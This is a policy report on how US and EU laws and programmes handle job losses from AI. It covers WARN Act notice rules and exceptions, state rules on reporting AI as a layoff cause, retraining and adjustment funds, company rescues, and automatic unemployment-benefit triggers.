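The WARN Act, a 1988 US law, requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. Notice must go to the workers or their union, the state office that helps displaced workers, and local government, according to the Department of Labor's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (WARN)* (1989). According to the law firm Proskauer's *Congress Proposes Major Overhaul of WARN*, a closing generally counts if at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs within 30 days,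 and a mass layoff counts if 500 people do, or if 50 do and they make up at least a third of the site's staff.

The translation agency has about sixty people, so it could close overnight without breaking the law. Ten agencies of that size in one city could dismiss 600 people in a year without sending any federal notices. Bloomberg Government's *Layoff Surge Spurs Fresh Push to Update Federal, State WARN Acts* reports that just over 39,000 workers received notices in October 2025. That was close to the highest monthly figure since 2020, but equal to only about 2% of the number of people laid off in an ordinary month. The Fair Warning Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would lower the threshold for a closing to five lost jobs.

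Larger companies can give shorter notice in certain cases, and two of these exceptions fit the kind of closures that AI might cause:

- **A faltering company** can delay notice of a closing while it is trying to raise money or win business that would keep it open, if giving notice would scare off the lender or customer. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) applies this test to the whole company, so a business with cash reserves can't use the exception for one failing site.
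- **Unforeseeable business circumstances** cover closings and mass layoffs that the employer couldn't reasonably have predicted 60 days earlier. The sudden loss of a major contract can qualify. Three years of slowly falling sales should not.

The law firm Jones Day's *Liquidating Chapter 11 Debtor Excused from Providing WARN Act Notification* (2022) lists two more exceptions, for natural disasters and for a "liquidating fiduciary", someone who is only winding up the business.

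The employer has to prove that an exception applies, give as much notice as it can, and explain why the notice is short. In the case of the trucking company Yellow, a bankruptcy court held that an employer loses the exceptions if its notices aren't detailed enough, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. An employer that breaks the rule owes up to 60 days' pay and benefits, and workers have to sue to get them. Spirit's former employees are suing, but the company has run out of money.

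The exception for faltering companies is there for a good reason. If a software company announced in 2028 that it might close in 60 days unless it refinanced its loans, its best staff and some clients would leave, and the lender might refuse to refinance. But the exception also gives workers the least warning of the type of failure that outsiders can foresee earliest, because loan due dates are known years ahead.

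### Reporting that AI was the cause

*These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) describes laws in three states. Connecticut's law took effect in October 2026. New York has asked employers since 2025 whether AI contributed to a layoff, and in the following year no employer's notice cited it. Companies cite AI more readily in public. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 announced US job cuts attributed to AI from January to November 2026, 21% of the total.

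California's SB 951, which amends the state's WARN Act, takes effect in July 2027. It applies when AI "wholly or substantially" causes displacement by replacing or automating jobs, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The state must publish a summary of these job losses every quarter. The law does not change the notice period, the penalties or the size thresholds, according to the law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026).

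That wording fits within-firm displacement much better than across-firm displacement. If an agency dismisses thirty editors and has AI do their work, it clearly has to report AI as the cause, provided it is large enough to be covered. If it closes because its clients now use AI themselves, the agency hasn't automated any work, so its lawyers could argue that the rule doesn't apply. A state could then record almost no AI job losses in an industry that collapsed because of AI.

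Congress has not passed a law on reporting AI-related job losses. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner would require companies to report these losses to the Department of Labor (Axios, *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill*, 2025), and House members introduced a version in June 2026. Warner and Senator Ted Budd also proposed a voluntary scheme in the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

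### Trade Adjustment Assistance and the EU's fund

The United States has tried linking help to the cause of job loss before. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports, and later extended it to some whose employers moved production abroad. The programme paid for training and living costs, and included the wage insurance for older workers. Congress let the power to approve new groups of workers expire in July 2022, and attempts to revive the programme have failed.

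Trade Adjustment Assistance worked fairly well for workers who were accepted. Some government investigators approved far more petitions than others, so chance partly decided who received help. Benjamin Hyman used this to estimate that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers whose petitions were denied, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end.

Workers had trouble qualifying because each group had to show that trade had caused its job losses. A similar program for AI would be even harder to run. In his Chicago Booth commentary, Raghuram Rajan asks how officials could tell a worker displaced by technology from one laid off because of bad business conditions or incompetence. If Getty Images cut staff, officials could spend months deciding whether to blame AI or the company's debts while the laid-off workers looked for jobs.

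The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* instead recommends helping everyone who loses a job. Rajan worries that generous benefits would force employers to offer higher wages to attract people, and so reduce hiring. The studies Levy Yeyati uses to set up his model suggest that this risk is smaller, at least in a weak job market. Extended benefits after the 2008 crisis had little effect on how quickly people found work, but they kept some people from giving up the search. Ten extra weeks of benefits lowered a long-term unemployed person's monthly chance of leaving the labour force by half a percentage point, from 9.3%.

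The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund began in 2007 by helping workers who had lost jobs to trade, and since 2021 it has covered any large restructuring, including one caused by automation. A country can apply when a company dismisses at least 200 people within four months. To reach that number, it can also add up job losses over six months at small companies in the same industry and region, and include self-employed people who have lost their work. Ten translation agencies that closed could therefore qualify together, along with their freelancers.

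The fund pays for training, job-search help and grants to start a business, but not for ordinary unemployment benefits or employer rescues. It is small, having offered roughly €700 million to about 170,000 workers since 2007, or about €4,000 each. It is also slow because EU institutions have to approve every application, so national employment services must act first and reclaim part of the money later.

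### Aid to companies

Governments can also try to prevent the closure. Bernstein and colleagues found that reorganisation usually protects more jobs than liquidation, both at the company and at businesses in the same street. Bankruptcy courts can encourage reorganisation by giving companies time and letting them drop leases they can't afford.

A bridge loan keeps a company open while it reorganises or looks for a buyer. Private lenders normally provide these loans if the business is worth saving, as they did for Getty. A government has a stronger case for lending when private lenders have largely stopped. In 2009 the US government financed the bankruptcies of General Motors and Chrysler because nobody else would. It eventually lost about $9 billion of the roughly $80 billion it put into the car industry. Both companies survived, though they closed factories and dealerships.

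The case for public loans is weaker for the software companies with debt due in 2028 and 2029, unless there is a general credit crisis. Lenders would probably keep most of these companies running, so a public loan would mainly protect owners and lenders, and the companies might still cut staff.

The main objection to all such aid is that it props up doomed companies. In the 1990s Japanese banks kept lending to companies that could not repay them. Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap found that healthy companies in industries full of such "zombies" invested less and hired fewer people. Broad support is also expensive. David Autor and colleagues estimated that US pandemic loans to keep small businesses' staff on the payroll cost $170,000 to $257,000 for each job saved for a year.

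Rescuing a translation agency with a subsidy could endanger its rivals, because it keeps the agency's clients from moving to them, and the extra work might have returned them to profit. The subsidy would do less harm if those clients would otherwise have moved to AI, but then the subsidised agency would have little future either.

The best reply is that a government can pay to delay a closure without expecting the company to recover. Suppose the agency loses $400,000 a year and a public body covers the loss for its last twelve months. That costs about $6,700 for each of its sixty workers, less than 60 days' pay for an editor, and they can look for work while they still have a job. This calculation holds only if losses don't grow quickly and the subsidy has a fixed end date. The subsidy is worth much more when many agencies would otherwise close at the same time and overload the local training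 system.

The public needs some services to continue, whoever provides them. When the British contractor Carillion went into liquidation in January 2018, the government funded the liquidator to keep hospitals clean and school meals cooked while other companies took over the contracts. Around three-quarters of its UK staff moved with the work. Shareholders lost their entire investment, so the intervention gave future owners little encouragement to take risks.

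Colleges need something similar, because a student halfway through a degree can't easily start again elsewhere. After a college in Massachusetts closed at short notice, the state passed a law in 2019 that requires it to check private colleges' finances every year. A college that may not be able to finish the current year and the next must prepare a plan for its students and tell them about the risk. The state does most of this screening in private, which reduces the risk that a public warning will cause a college to fail.

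Support for local news can be tied to the publisher or to the journalist's job. Canada gives publishers a tax credit for part of their newsroom salaries, and the credit ends if the paper closes. In Britain, the BBC pays for about 165 reporters who work for local news companies and cover local councils. If one of those companies closes, the BBC can give its contract to another.

### What to prepare now and what to start automatically

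Unemployment insurance that includes freelancers, wage insurance, a fund for unpaid wages and a way to add training places quickly would all help whether jobs disappear slowly or suddenly. If displacement stays gradual, few people claim at once and the cost stays low. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) that uncertainty about the pace is no excuse for failing to help workers now. That argument is strongest for these measures.

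Workers should not have to wait for legislation to get extra help in a crisis. Expanding unemployment benefits in a severe downturn currently requires an act of Congress (Office of Senator Bennet, 2024). Wyden's bill would make part of this expansion automatic by paying benefits for 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%.

An industry collapse could easily fail to activate that trigger. In a state with 5 million workers and 4% unemployment, another 225,000 people would have to lose their jobs for the rate to reach 8.5%. A trigger based on one industry in one region would activate much sooner. Suppose a region has a million workers, of whom 20,000 work in IT services, and about 400 of those claim unemployment benefits in a normal quarter. If three companies close and 1,500 more IT workers claim benefits, the region's unemployment rate rises by only 0.15 percentage points, but claims from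 the industry are almost five times their usual level. States already know which employer each claimant worked for, so they could calculate the increase in an industry's claims within weeks.

A trigger must also not switch off too early. People whose regular benefits run out can drop out of the count of claimants while they are still out of work. A 2025 bill summarised by the Office of Senator Bennet (2025) would have fixed this by also counting people on extended benefits.

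The thresholds in the table are only illustrations.

| Measure | What could start it |
|---|---|
| Longer unemployment benefits in a region | Claims from one industry reach three times their usual level for a quarter |
| More training places | The same rise in claims, or closure notices covering 5% of an industry's local jobs |
| Payment of unpaid wages | A court orders a liquidation |
| Money to finish teaching or keep a service running | A regulator finds that the provider can't fund the next year |
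| Loans to companies | Nothing automatic; officials decide case by case |

Automatic triggers suit help for people better than help for companies because a mistaken trigger does less harm. If a rise in unemployment claims turns out to be temporary, the state has paid a few extra weeks of benefits to people who really are out of work. Loans released to a whole industry by mistake go to companies that didn't need them or won't survive anyway.

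These policies also need funding. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would create an industry-funded "AI Horizon Fund" to pay for training and a stronger safety net, according to supporters quoted in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026). *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a tax on AI tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies use to measure and charge for use. The tax would fund work in housing, infrastructure and care if AI caused mass unemployment. A levy on AI has one advantage over the payroll tax when whole companies close, because AI companies would still be there to pay it.
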